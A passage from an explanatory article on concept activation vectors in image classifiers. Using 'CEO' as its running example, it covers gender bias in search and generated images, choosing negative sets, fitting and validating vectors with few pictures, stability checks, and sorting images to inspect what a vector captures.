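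Google's results later changed, but perhaps not very deeply. *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (Feng and Shah, 2022) tested Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex by making small changes to the queries. According to the University of Washington, a search for "CEO" now gave proportions of men and women that matched current statistics, but adding "United States" to the query returned fewer women. Two analysts using the same search engine in the same week could therefore build quite different folders of CEO images, so the exact query and date are worth recording.

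Image generators, a newer source of example pictures, have similar problems. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that 77.5% of the CEO pictures from four generators showed men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the share of men in generated pictures of 75 professions closely followed US labour statistics (a correlation of 0.87), but exceeded them by about 12 points on average in stereotypically male professions. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that more recent generators still underrepresent women, who made up between 1% and 18% of generated scientists, depending on the model, compared with 48% of US scientists.

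The wording of the prompt also affects the pictures. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) used Midjourney to generate two pictures for each of 67 occupations, one from a prompt that named the occupation and one from a prompt that described the role. Neither prompt specified a gender. The pictures showed a man 82.1% of the time when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role. Prompts for "a CEO" and "a person who runs a large company" may therefore produce different concept sets.

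Two studies of the image generator DALL-E 3 got opposite results when they asked for pictures of one worker. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, found that only about 35% of the pictures for stereotypically male occupations showed a man. When they asked for two people, such as a CEO and an assistant, the share of men in the male-stereotyped role rose to about 75%. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, asked only for a single worker and found just one woman in all their pictures of occupations with a majority of men. The two teams used different occupations and prompts, and Wan and Chang made only three pictures per occupation in the single-person test. No single percentage describes how DALL-E 3 depicts a CEO, so an analyst has to count the men and women in their own set of pictures.

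A set of pictures with equal numbers of men and women would still show them differently. In pictures from two generators, Leppälampi and colleagues found that 72.9% of the women were smiling, compared with 29.5% of the men, and that the men were about twice as likely to have wrinkles or grey hair. If CEO pictures follow this pattern, a gender-balanced set would still link authority with age in men and with smiling in women.

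### How much the pictures of one idea have in common

An analyst can count attributes such as gender, age and clothing, but it is harder to say whether pictures of an abstract idea have anything in common that a vector could represent. *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts* (Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli, 2024) compared 500 very abstract nouns, such as "accountability", with 500 very concrete ones, such as "banana". For each noun, the study collected up to 25 pictures from the search engine Bing and up to 500 from Flickr, a photo-sharing site where users add their own tags.

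They recorded each picture's activations in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Only 36 of those labels were also among their nouns. For each picture, they found the most similar pictures in the whole collection and calculated what percentage belonged to the same noun. The table gives the averages.

| Pictures | Abstract nouns | Concrete nouns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bing, 25 per noun | 2.83% | 26.44% |
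| Flickr, 25 per noun | 3.71% | 6.67% |
| Flickr, up to 500 per noun | 2.27% | 6.63% |

With Bing, a picture of a concrete noun had between six and seven pictures of the same noun among its 25 nearest neighbours, while a picture of an abstract noun usually had one or none. That is still far more than the roughly 0.1% of neighbours that would match by chance, so the pictures of an abstract noun do have a little in common. Some of what they share is superficial, since comparing only colours, with 25 Flickr pictures per noun, gave 1.70% for abstract nouns, nearly half the transformer's score.

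The source of the pictures affected concrete nouns much more than abstract ones. Bing's pictures of bananas look alike because a search engine chooses clear examples, while Flickr's users tag whatever they happen to have photographed. For an abstract noun, even a search engine has few standard pictures to choose from. CEO probably lies between the two groups, since a photograph can show the person but not the job. Tater and colleagues left out nouns in the middle of the scale, so their figures give no direct estimate for CEO.

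They also identified five common reasons why pictures of the same noun differ. The noun may have several meanings. The same thing may appear in different surroundings. People may imagine an idea such as equality in different ways. Popular culture may give a word another association, so that a search for "office" returns scenes from the television series *The Office*. Finally, some ideas have no distinctive appearance, and people illustrate them by writing the word on the picture. Thirteen people who applied these categories to pairs of pictures agreed only moderately, so the categories are not clearly separated.

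If an analyst's CEO pictures are as varied as chief executives really are, they may have too little in common to give a stable vector. Pictures that look alike will give a stable vector, but their likeness probably comes from a search engine, a photographer or the analyst's own taste. Consistency is therefore a reason for suspicion in a set of CEO pictures, even though it is a good sign for a concrete object such as a banana.

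### Vectors for moods

*Enabling Creative Expression with Concept Activation Vectors* (Kim and Lentz, 2022) introduced Mood Board Search, a Google tool that lets artists and photographers search a collection with a set of pictures instead of a word. The tool uses existing classifiers, including GoogLeNet, to make concept vectors for ideas as vague as "peaceful".

Google Research's *Mood Board Search* (2022) describes a program that lets a user upload a few pictures that evoke an idea, fits a vector to them, and returns the pictures in a collection that match it best. The program also cuts each picture in the collection into 15 segments to show which part matches. The user can then add or delete pictures, give some more or less weight, and retrain the vector until it expresses the idea well.

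Kim and Lentz write that the results are best when the pictures share a visual quality, such as colour, pattern, texture or composition. For example, a user who wants "peaceful" may upload pictures of misty, pale blue lakes. The resulting vector for pale, smooth, horizontal scenes will return pictures that feel peaceful to that user, but it would probably miss a picture of a sleeping child in a bright red blanket.

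Mismatches between the model's version of a concept and the user's hardly matter to an artist, and Kim and Lentz report that they often led to inspiring results. They are a problem for someone auditing a classifier. The user decides when the vector is good enough, so repeated retraining moves it towards what the user expects to see. A person who expects chief executives to be men in suits could keep adjusting the CEO folder until the results showed men in suits, and would consider this a success.

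### Choosing the negative set

Kim and Lentz's tool also lets users add pictures of their concept's opposite. For "peaceful", that might be a riot, but a job has no obvious opposite. If an analyst contrasts chief executives with builders in overalls, suits and offices become even better clues to which set a picture belongs to. An abstract idea needs contrasting pictures that resemble the concept pictures in everything except the idea.

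The choice of negative pictures can change how well a suit distinguishes CEOs, even when the CEO pictures stay the same. Suppose an analyst has 30 CEO pictures, 28 of which show a suit, and 30 random pictures, 2 of which do. The rule "suit means CEO" is right about 28 pictures in each set, or 56 out of 60 (93%). If the analyst replaces the random pictures with 30 others, 28 of which show suits, the rule is still right about 28 CEO pictures but only 2 of the negatives. It now scores 30 out of 60 (50%), no better than chance.

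The calculation works for any visible cue. If a share $p$ of the concept set and a share $q$ of an equally large negative set show the cue, the rule "cue means CEO" has an accuracy of:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p + (1-q)}{2}$$

The score depends only on the gap between $p$ and $q$. An analyst can count suits, ties, desks, grey hair and legible words in both sets of pictures and work out these scores before fitting anything. For example, if 89% of the people in the CEO pictures are men, as in Google's 2013 results, and half of the people in the negative set are men, then the rule "man means CEO" scores about 70%.

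Random pictures make poor negatives for CEO for an even simpler reason, which is that many of them contain no people. If all 30 CEO pictures show a person and only 3 of the random ones do, "person means CEO" scores 95%, slightly more than the rule about suits. The resulting vector could largely be a vector for people. Changing the negatives changes which clues remain available:

| Negative set | Clues that could still separate the CEO pictures |
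| --- | --- |
| Random pictures | A person, a suit, an indoor setting |
| Random people | A suit, an office, age, gender |
| Other people in suits | An office, age, gender, pose |
| Colleagues with similar clothes, age, gender and surroundings | Pose, expression and whatever the analyst failed to match |

When the negatives match the CEO pictures on one cue, the classifier often relies on another. If every negative shows a suit, but 20 of the CEO pictures and only 5 of the negatives show grey hair, the rule "grey hair means CEO" classifies 75% of the pictures correctly. The source of the pictures can also be a cue, because stock photographs tend to be sharper and better lit than snapshots. Both sets should therefore come from the same kind of source.

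To avoid judging people by their looks, an analyst could start from records of who holds the job. They could take portraits from companies' staff pages, separate the chief executives from their colleagues, and match the two groups for clothes, age and gender. Anyone listed as chief executive would count as a CEO, whether they wore a T-shirt or a suit. The classifier might well score close to 50% on new portraits, which would mean it had found no reliable difference between the two groups in the activations. The analyst could easily have missed this after scoring 93% against random pictures.

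## Computing the vector from a few dozen images

Turning two folders of pictures into a concept vector takes only a few lines of code. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for a software library, goes through the process for GoogLeNet. It includes "ceo" in a sample list of concepts, although it computes vectors only for textures and random pictures. The steps are the same for any folder:

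1. Choose a layer of the network. The tutorial tries three neighbouring layers in the middle of GoogLeNet, including the one usually called mixed4d.
2. Run every picture through the network as far as that layer and record its activations.
3. Flatten the activations, which means writing them out as one long list, always in the same order. For mixed4d, with its 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, the list has 103,488 numbers.
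4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the lists of the concept set from those of the negative set.
5. Take the classifier's weights, one per activation, as an arrow pointing towards the concept set, and divide them by the arrow's length so that the result has length 1.

The concept vector is the unit normal to the classifier's flat boundary, meaning that it is perpendicular to the boundary and has length one. In 2017, Kim and colleagues added unscaled vectors to images' activations and conceded that this was a bit ad hoc, since a vector's length may depend on how the analyst fitted the classifier. Dividing the vector by its length removes that problem.

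Flattening gives each of the 196 positions its own weights, so a tie in the middle of the frame and a tie in the lower left corner involve different numbers. If most CEO pictures are centred portraits, the vector will partly describe where things are. An alternative is to average each channel over all positions, which leaves 528 numbers. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this average for most of its results.

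Kim and colleagues' smallest concept set, for "arms", had 30 hand-collected pictures, and their largest had 500. For other concepts, they deliberately left out available pictures because real users may not have many. Captum's tutorial uses 120 pictures per set, and *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60.

### Three ways to fit the arrow

Let $h_i$ be the network's activations for picture $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the picture is from the concept set and −1 if it is from the negative set. The classifier, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, assigns picture $i$ to the concept when $w\cdot h_i+b$ is positive.

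Logistic regression converts this sum into a probability and chooses the weights that make the correct answers most probable:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-t_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

A linear support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary so that the gap between the two sets is as wide as possible, while tolerating some pictures inside the gap or on the wrong side:

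$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\left(0,\ 1-t_i(w\cdot h_i+b)\right)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures, and in both formulas $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. A picture far enough on its own side of the boundary adds nothing to the sum, so the boundary depends only on the other pictures, called support vectors. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that the SVM is the default in the method's original code.

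The third method needs no fitting at all. The analyst averages the activations of each set and subtracts:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{concept}}-\bar h_{\text{negative}}$$

These methods can disagree even on very simple data. In the earlier example with two activations, one for parallel lines and one for green, the striped pictures landed at (8, 2), (9, 3) and (7, 4) and the random ones at (2, 3), (1, 4) and (3, 2). The averages are (8, 3) and (2, 3), so the difference of means points along (1, 0), which involves only parallel lines. The boundary perpendicular to this vector is vertical and leaves a gap of 4 between the sets. An SVM with a very small penalty would tilt the boundary to widen the gap to 4.47. Its vector for "striped" is about (0.89, 0.45), which is 27 degrees from the difference of means. It therefore includes some green, even though green is equally strong in both sets on average.

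On real networks, the methods agree better than this. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones for each vector. On Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, the average cosine between the SVM's vector and the mean-based one was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. (Their method subtracts the average of all the pictures from the concept average, but the result always points in the same direction as the difference of means.) They partly explain this agreement by noting that when there are far more activations than pictures, most of the pictures become support vectors, so the SVM also depends on nearly all the pictures in both sets.

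The mean-based vectors also separated the sets slightly better on Inception-v3 (95% against 93%), and took 0.4 seconds to compute instead of 45. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) also use the difference of means in *ConEx*, because they consider it less sensitive to small disturbances than a classifier. They cut each concept out of its image before averaging, which keeps the background from affecting the vector. This works for a bird's beak but not for "CEO", because a job has no outline in an image.

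### One concept against another

The negative set can show another concept instead of random images. Kim and colleagues describe relative vectors, for which the analyst fits a classifier between two concepts, such as CEO and doctor. Projecting a picture's activations onto the vector shows which concept the picture resembles more. With more than two concepts, the researchers contrasted each one with all the others combined.

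The difference of means makes it easy to see what a relative vector leaves out. Suppose the analyst computes a CEO vector and a doctor vector against the same random pictures and subtracts one from the other:

$$(\bar h_{\text{CEO}}-\bar h_{\text{random}})-(\bar h_{\text{doctor}}-\bar h_{\text{random}})=\bar h_{\text{CEO}}-\bar h_{\text{doctor}}$$

The random pictures cancel, and so does everything that CEO and doctor pictures have in common on average, such as an adult facing the camera indoors. The remaining vector includes the contrast between suits and lab coats. Lawyers also wear suits, so a vector for CEO against lawyer would lose most of the suit component and might point in quite a different direction. Anyone who reports "the CEO vector" should therefore say what the CEO pictures were contrasted with.

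### Sixty pictures and 103,488 numbers

Suppose an analyst has 30 CEO pictures and 30 random ones, and the classifier gets all 60 right. This result is worthless as evidence. To see why, one can ask for weights that give exactly 1 for every CEO picture and −1 for every random one:

$$w\cdot h_i+b=t_i \qquad (i=1,\dots,60)$$

That is 60 equations with 103,489 unknowns, the weights and the constant. Such a system always has a solution if no picture's activations are an exact weighted average of the others' (with negative weights allowed), and real photographs almost always meet this condition. The solution exists for any values of $t_i$, so a flat boundary would separate the two groups perfectly even if the analyst assigned all 60 labels by coin toss.

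At this layer, a linear classifier can separate up to 103,489 pictures in general position, however they are labelled. Averaging each channel over its positions lowers the limit to 529, still far more pictures than most concept sets contain. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) note in *Concept Activation Regions* that linear separation is usually easier in layers with more activations. A high score in a wide early layer may therefore be weak evidence of how the network organises the concept.

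Only held-out accuracy is informative, and with so few pictures it is imprecise. In the proportions that Kim and colleagues used, 60 pictures leave 45 for fitting and 15 for testing. If the classifier gets 14 of the 15 right, its accuracy is 93%. A standard way to put a 95% interval around a proportion $p$ from $n$ trials is Wilson's formula, with $z=1.96$:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

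For 14 out of 15, the interval runs from about 70% to 99%. The classifier clearly does better than chance, since guessing by coin toss would get 14 or more right only about once in 2,000 attempts. But the analyst can't tell whether its accuracy is mediocre or almost perfect.

This uncertainty also affects the comparison with an untrained network. An analyst would need roughly 255 held-out pictures per network to have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 92% from one of 84% at the usual 5% significance level, if each network had its own test pictures. Testing both networks on the same pictures reduces the number needed when they tend to make the same mistakes, but 15 would still be too few.

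With cross-validation, the analyst can test on all 60 pictures by splitting them into four groups of 15 and testing each group with a classifier fitted to the other three. With 56 of 60 correct, the interval narrows to about 84% to 97%, although this is slightly optimistic because the four classifiers share most of their fitting pictures. Photographs of the same executive or from the same shoot should go into the same group. Otherwise the classifier can succeed by recognising a face or backdrop it has already seen.

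### The best classifier and the concept's own direction

The direction that best separates two sets of pictures can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, even with unlimited pictures. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that users of concept vectors have often confused the two.

Consider a layer with two activations. Stripes raise only the first one, and brightness raises both equally. With $s$ for stripes and $d$ for brightness, the activations are:

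$$x=s\,(1,0)+d\,(1,1)=(s+d,\ d)$$

Adding stripes to a picture moves its activations along (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the concept's direction. A classifier with these weights would measure $s+d$ and fail to distinguish bright pictures from striped ones. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first, which leaves only $s$, so its weights are (1, −1).

Four pictures are enough to check this. The two without stripes, one dark and one bright, have activations (0, 0) and (3, 3), and the two with stripes have activations (1, 0) and (4, 3). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 0 for both pictures without stripes and 1 for both with stripes, which separates the two sets perfectly. The sets average (1.5, 1.5) without stripes and (2.5, 1.5) with stripes, so the difference of means is (1, 0).

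The classifier's arrow is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction. It gives a large negative weight to the second activation, which has nothing to do with stripes, because subtracting that activation helps remove the effect of brightness. This is ideal for detecting stripes in a new picture. But moving the activations along (1, −1) to simulate "more stripes" would also lower the second activation, which real stripes don't do.

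The size of the discrepancy depends on the noise. If brightness has variance $V$ and each activation also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best linear classifier points along:

$$\left(1,\ -\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2}\right)$$

Without the extra noise this is (1, −1). When the two variances are equal it is (1, −0.5). As the independent noise grows it approaches (1, 0), because the second activation becomes a poor predictor of the brightness in the first.

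Pahde and colleagues distinguish between a filter, which is the classifier's weights, and a pattern, which is the direction in which the concept moves the activations. They estimate the pattern by predicting the activations from the concept label, the reverse of what a classifier does. They prove that, for a concept that is either present or absent, this estimate is the difference of means.

To compare the two methods on real networks, they needed concepts whose true direction they could measure. They stamped dates onto some pictures from a skin-cancer collection, brightened some X-rays of hands and generated artificial birds with interchangeable parts. They had each picture with and without the concept, so they could find the concept's true direction by subtracting one set of activations from the other. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of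 means was closer to this direction than the SVM's vector was. The SVM was better at separating the pictures, as expected.

Nobody can run that test for "CEO", because editing a photograph can't change a person's job while leaving the person and their clothes the same. An analyst can add a suit to a portrait and measure the direction for "suit", but no such edit exists for being a CEO.

The advantage of the difference of means also depends on unrelated noise being independent of which set a picture belongs to, which is probably not true of CEO pictures. Pahde and colleagues prove that such independent noise leaves the difference unchanged on average. Suppose that $d$ in the example stands for a suit instead of brightness, $s$ for whatever is distinctive about chief executives, and that $d$ is 0.8 higher on average in the concept set. The difference of means is then $(1,0)+0.8\,(1,1)=(1.8,\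 0.8)$, which is about 24 degrees off because it includes the suit. As long as suits vary within both sets, a classifier can still find (1, −1) and cancel them. For a concept with strong confounds, the classifier may therefore detect the concept better, though neither method recovers its true direction. It makes sense to compute both vectors, because a small cosine between them suggests that something else varies along with the concept.

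Multiplying one activation by 1,000 makes its entry in the difference of means 1,000 times larger, but makes its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression 1,000 times smaller. Analysts can reduce a classifier's sensitivity to scale by rescaling every activation to a similar range before fitting it. In Pahde and colleagues' experiments, this brought the classifiers' vectors closer to the true direction.

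### What changes with the random pictures

Two analysts with the same CEO folder will get different vectors if they draw different random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly this variation shrinks. They keep the concept pictures fixed, draw $N$ random pictures and fit a logistic regression with weights $\beta_N$. Their theorem says that, as $N$ grows:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\ \to\ \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$$

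The weights follow a bell-shaped distribution around a limit $\beta_\infty$, and under a further technical condition their variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The theorem requires that random pictures surround the average concept picture on all sides and that extreme activations are rare. It also assumes that the weights converge to a limit, which Wenkmann and Garreau check by experiment but do not prove.

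They derive similar results for the SVM and for the difference of means. The result for the difference of means is elementary, because the variance of an average over $N$ independent images is proportional to $1/N$.

The theorem describes very large $N$, so their experiments with 10 to 300 random pictures are a better guide to practice. For each $N$ they computed 50 vectors for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50, summed the variances of the entries, and fitted a curve of the form $a/N+b$. The table shows the values of their curves for one layer at two values of $N$.

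| Method | Variance at N = 50 | Variance at N = 300 | Part that does not shrink (b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Logistic regression | 0.254 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| SVM | 0.548 | 0.498 | 0.488 |

If the variance fell exactly as $1/N$, using six times as many random pictures would cut it to a sixth. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the SVM hardly improves. Wenkmann and Garreau write that the variability decays approximately as $1/N$ for every method, which overstates the SVM's improvement in this table.

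Randomness in the fitting itself may be one reason. Schmalwasser and colleagues refitted each vector against 30 different random sets, and they note that their SVM's fitting procedure includes random steps. On Inception-v3, the SVM vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.34 with one another, compared with 0.80 for the mean-based vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the random starting point made little difference, but they tested logistic regression instead of an SVM, on a small network for tabular data.

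They recommend the difference of means with as many random pictures as the analyst can process, at least when the vector itself needs to be stable. Random pictures are easy to find. Scores computed from the vector can still be unstable for other reasons.

### What changes with the concept pictures

Stability of this kind is no evidence that the vector represents a concept, because the theorem does not require the concept pictures to have anything in common. Suppose the "CEO" folder contains $n$ pictures picked at random from the same collection as the negatives. An analyst who keeps this folder and redraws the $N$ negatives will find that two difference-of-means vectors have an average cosine of about:

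$$\frac{N}{n+N}$$

The two vectors agree because both contain the average of the same $n$ pictures. With 60 pictures in each set, the cosine is 0.5. With 540 negatives it rises to 0.9, and with 5,940 it reaches 0.99, even though the folder has no theme. The 0.80 that Schmalwasser and colleagues report for mean-based vectors should therefore be compared with 0.5 rather than 0.

This leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of concept pictures. Another analyst would have collected pictures of other chief executives and computed a different vector, however many random pictures both of them used. Wenkmann and Garreau examined part of this variation in a further experiment by drawing concept sets of different sizes from one pool. They found that larger sets gave more stable vectors, but caution that a large set can still represent the intended concept badly.

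A split-half comparison measures this variation without new pictures. The analyst randomly divides the concept set in half, computes a vector from each half, and takes the cosine between the two vectors, then repeats this for many random splits. Each half needs its own negative images, because sharing them would raise the cosine for the same reason that sharing concept images does.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of comparison to language models. They had two language models write pairs of stories about 1,036 concepts and their opposites, and computed difference-of-means vectors from the activations of six models. Ranking new stories with a vector computed from only 8 stories on each side put a story about the concept above one about its opposite 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Yet two vectors for the same concept,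 computed from separate groups of 8 stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to 0.91 to 0.93, and vectors from two halves of the full set of 1,000 had a cosine of 0.994 or above.

A classifier can become accurate with far fewer images than it needs for a reliable direction, because many different directions separate the same two groups. A CEO vector with 93% held-out accuracy might still point in a very different direction from one computed from another 30 images.

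A rule from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, helps to interpret a split-half result. If two vectors from sets of a given size have a cosine of $r$, sets $k$ times as large should give about:

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For difference-of-means vectors, this follows because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of pictures. Extrapolating from the cosines for 8 stories on this basis gives cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches what Scherbakov and colleagues measured. The predictions are slightly too low for their largest sets.

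Suppose an analyst has 30 CEO pictures and 30 negatives, splits each group in half, and finds an average cosine of 0.4 between the vectors computed from the two halves. The formula then suggests a cosine of about 0.57 between the vector from the full set and one from another set of the same size. Reaching 0.9 would take around 200 CEO pictures and as many negatives.

For image networks, Astolfi and colleagues made split-half comparisons for 41 concepts, mostly textures, materials and objects, using real photographs and pictures from three image generators. Agreement between halves rose with the number of pictures for both kinds, but it was higher for generated pictures at every set size, which they attribute to the generators' lack of variety. Vectors from real and generated pictures of the same concept were still quite different, with an average cosine of only 0.54 to 0.59, depending on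 the generator.

One of their concepts, "guitarist", is an occupation. The vectors computed from real and generated pictures of guitarists had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.82, well above the average. But pictures of guitarists usually include a guitar, and there is no comparable object for chief executives.

Both halves come from one folder and share its biases, so a high split-half cosine for CEO could mean that the analyst has enough pictures, or that all of them show the same kind of man in the same kind of office. A better test is to build a second folder from a different source, such as company staff pages instead of a search engine, and compare the two folders' vectors. If the split-half cosine is high within each folder but the cosine between the two folders' vectors is low, the source of the pictures has shaped at least one of the vectors.

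### Concepts that no single direction fits

All these methods assume that a single vector can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar give an example where this fails. A network may tell tigers, lions, zebras and cows apart even though no flat boundary in its activations separates the striped animals from the plain ones. With two activations, this happens if the four animals sit at the corners of a square, with tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0) and cows at (0, 1). The striped animals and the plain ones both average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero, even though the activations show exactly which animals have stripes.

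Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the arrow with a region that can consist of several separate patches. They start from a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that is large when two lists of activations are close together, and define the concept's density at a point $h$:

$$\rho(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(h,\,h_i^{\text{concept}})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(h,\,h_i^{\text{negative}})$$

The region is defined as the set of points with positive density, where concept pictures are more tightly packed than negative ones. In practice, an SVM with the same kernel finds the region's border, so the border can curve.

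They tested the idea on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. On new examples the curved border was considerably more accurate than a flat one, especially in the later layers. For the birds, they also calculated the share of each species' pictures that fell inside a region such as "yellow wings". This share correlated at 0.86 with the share of pictures that people had labelled with the attribute. However, all these concepts were closely tied to the networks' training labels, so the results are weaker evidence about ideas like CEO.

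Images of CEOs might well form several clusters in the network's activations, perhaps one for studio portraits of people in suits and another for founders in hoodies on a stage. A single vector would average the two groups, while a region could include both. But a region could just as easily include unrelated clusters, so one fitted to a mix of lemons and lighthouses might also score well on new pictures of lemons and lighthouses. A region also has no single direction, because the density rises in a different direction at each point. An analyst who wants to know what "more CEO" does to a picture would therefore need a separate vector for every picture.

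Sorting the images by hand is a more practical check when there are only a few dozen. The analyst can divide the CEO folder into studio portraits and everything else, fit a vector to each group using separate negatives, and compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If it is far below the similarity for random splits of the same sizes, the folder contains at least two visual ideas, and the single CEO vector blends them.

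## Checking the vector by sorting and generating images

Held-out accuracy measures how well a vector separates two sets of pictures, but it doesn't show which visible features the separation depends on. An analyst can get a first idea of these features by applying the vector to other pictures and looking at the best matches.

To do this, the analyst takes pictures that played no part in fitting the vector $v$, records each one's activations $h$ at the same layer, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

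$$\cos(h,v)=\frac{h\cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

The analyst then sorts the pictures by this number and looks at both ends of the list. In the earlier example of a layer with one activation for parallel lines and one for green, the difference of means gave (1, 0) as the direction for "striped". Three new pictures might score as follows:

| Picture | Activations | $h\cdot v$ | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
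| Pinstripe jacket | (6, 1) | 6 | 0.99 |
| Zebra in long grass | (9, 6) | 9 | 0.83 |
| Lawn | (1, 7) | 1 | 0.14 |

The jacket comes first even though the zebra has the higher activation for parallel lines, because cosine similarity divides by the length of $h$, and the green around the zebra makes its $h$ longer. Sorting by cosine therefore ranks pictures higher when they show the concept and little else. With a CEO vector, a plain studio portrait could rank above a photograph of a famous executive on a crowded factory floor for this reason alone.

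### Pinstripes and neckties

Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", and the top three were all pinstripes. They also sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", and the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

They present sorting as a qualitative check and write only that pinstripes "may relate" to the clothes a CEO might wear. They also propose sorting as a way to reveal bias in the example pictures. The pinstripe result is best read this way, as evidence that many of the people in the CEO folder wear suits.

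The pinstripes are much weaker evidence that the vector represents the idea of a CEO, because a vector for "suit" should also rank them at the top. If anything, they suggest that the vector represents suits, since we would not expect a vector that captured the job apart from the clothes to rank pinstripes above deckchairs.

The necktie sort is better designed because every picture shows a tie and the wearers differ. It is fairly good evidence that the "model women" vector responds to women, but it can't show whether the vector distinguishes models from other women. An equivalent test for CEO would sort pictures of people in suits and check whether the chief executives come first.

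Three pictures are also very few. Suppose there were 30 pictures of stripes, 6 of them pinstripes. If the order were random, three pinstripes would come out on top only about once in 200 tries:

$$\frac{6}{30}\times\frac{5}{29}\times\frac{4}{28}\approx 0.005$$

That makes the result look more impressive than it is, because even a random vector doesn't put pictures in a completely random order. Pinstripes look alike, so their activations are similar and they tend to land near each other in the list. If the 30 pictures formed five tight groups of six, all equally distinct from one another, a random vector would put the pinstripes on top about one time in five. Kim and colleagues show no comparison between the CEO vector and a random one, so a reader can't tell how unusual their result is.

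The paper's appendix also uses a lab coat vector to sort pictures of CEOs, doctors, bosses and model women, and a suit vector to sort pictures of CEOs, head nurses, bosses and model women. It shows the three most similar and three least similar pictures for each group. These sorts test the lab coat and suit vectors rather than the CEO vector, and both "lab coat" and "suit" are ImageNet labels. Another example, corgis sorted by a vector for "porous", shows a general weakness of the method. Sorting always puts some pictures at the top, so three corgis will rank as the most porous even if the concept doesn't apply to corgis.

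Sorting CEO pictures by suit should put the executives who are not wearing one at the bottom of the list. An analyst who wants a CEO vector that depends less on suits could look there for examples. If even the bottom three are in suits, the analyst will need to add pictures from another source.

### Sorting pictures that lack the concept

An analyst can also use the vector to sort pictures that contain no chief executives. If the top-ranked pictures share a feature, that feature can't be the job itself.

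*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) turned this idea into an experiment on ResNet-50 with 148 kinds of object. For "horse", the researchers fitted an ordinary linear classifier to 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly accepted 50. They fitted a second classifier to separate these 50 mistakes from the original pictures without horses, so neither of its sets contained a horse.

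These second classifiers recognised the objects in new pictures with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from things that appear alongside the object. Some of the mistakes may have been pictures of things that resemble the object, as a donkey resembles a horse, so backgrounds may not explain all of the overlap. But resemblance is also a problem for "CEO", since a bank manager resembles a chief executive at least as closely.

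They also sorted 100 test pictures of cars by the vector for "car". The top pictures were street scenes with road and buildings. When they instead fitted a vector to match the outlines of the cars, close views of shiny metal came first. Every picture contained a car, so the order depended only on what kind of car picture each vector matched best.

To find out which part of a picture earns its place in the list, an analyst can split the product of vector and activations by position. At each position $p$, the contribution is a sum over the channels $c$:

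$$\phi_p=\sum_c v_{c,p}\,h_{c,p}$$

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues added an equal share of the classifier's constant to each of these contributions and drew the results as a heat map over each picture. Vectors for "building" often depended on the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The researchers had not noticed this pattern with their other visualisation methods. A heat map for a CEO picture could show whether its score comes from the lapels, the face or the office wall. If it comes from the face, the analyst still has to work out whether age, gender or a confident expression is responsible.

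The top images can also be unrepresentative of the rest of the list. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's advice to look at images from several points along it. If the top ten for CEO show men in pinstripes but the next hundred show all sorts of indoor scenes with a person, the vector is less specific than the top ten suggest.

### Generating a picture from the vector

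Sorting can only find what is already in the collection. With activation maximisation, the analyst makes a new picture that matches the vector as closely as possible:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{f_l(x)\cdot v}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

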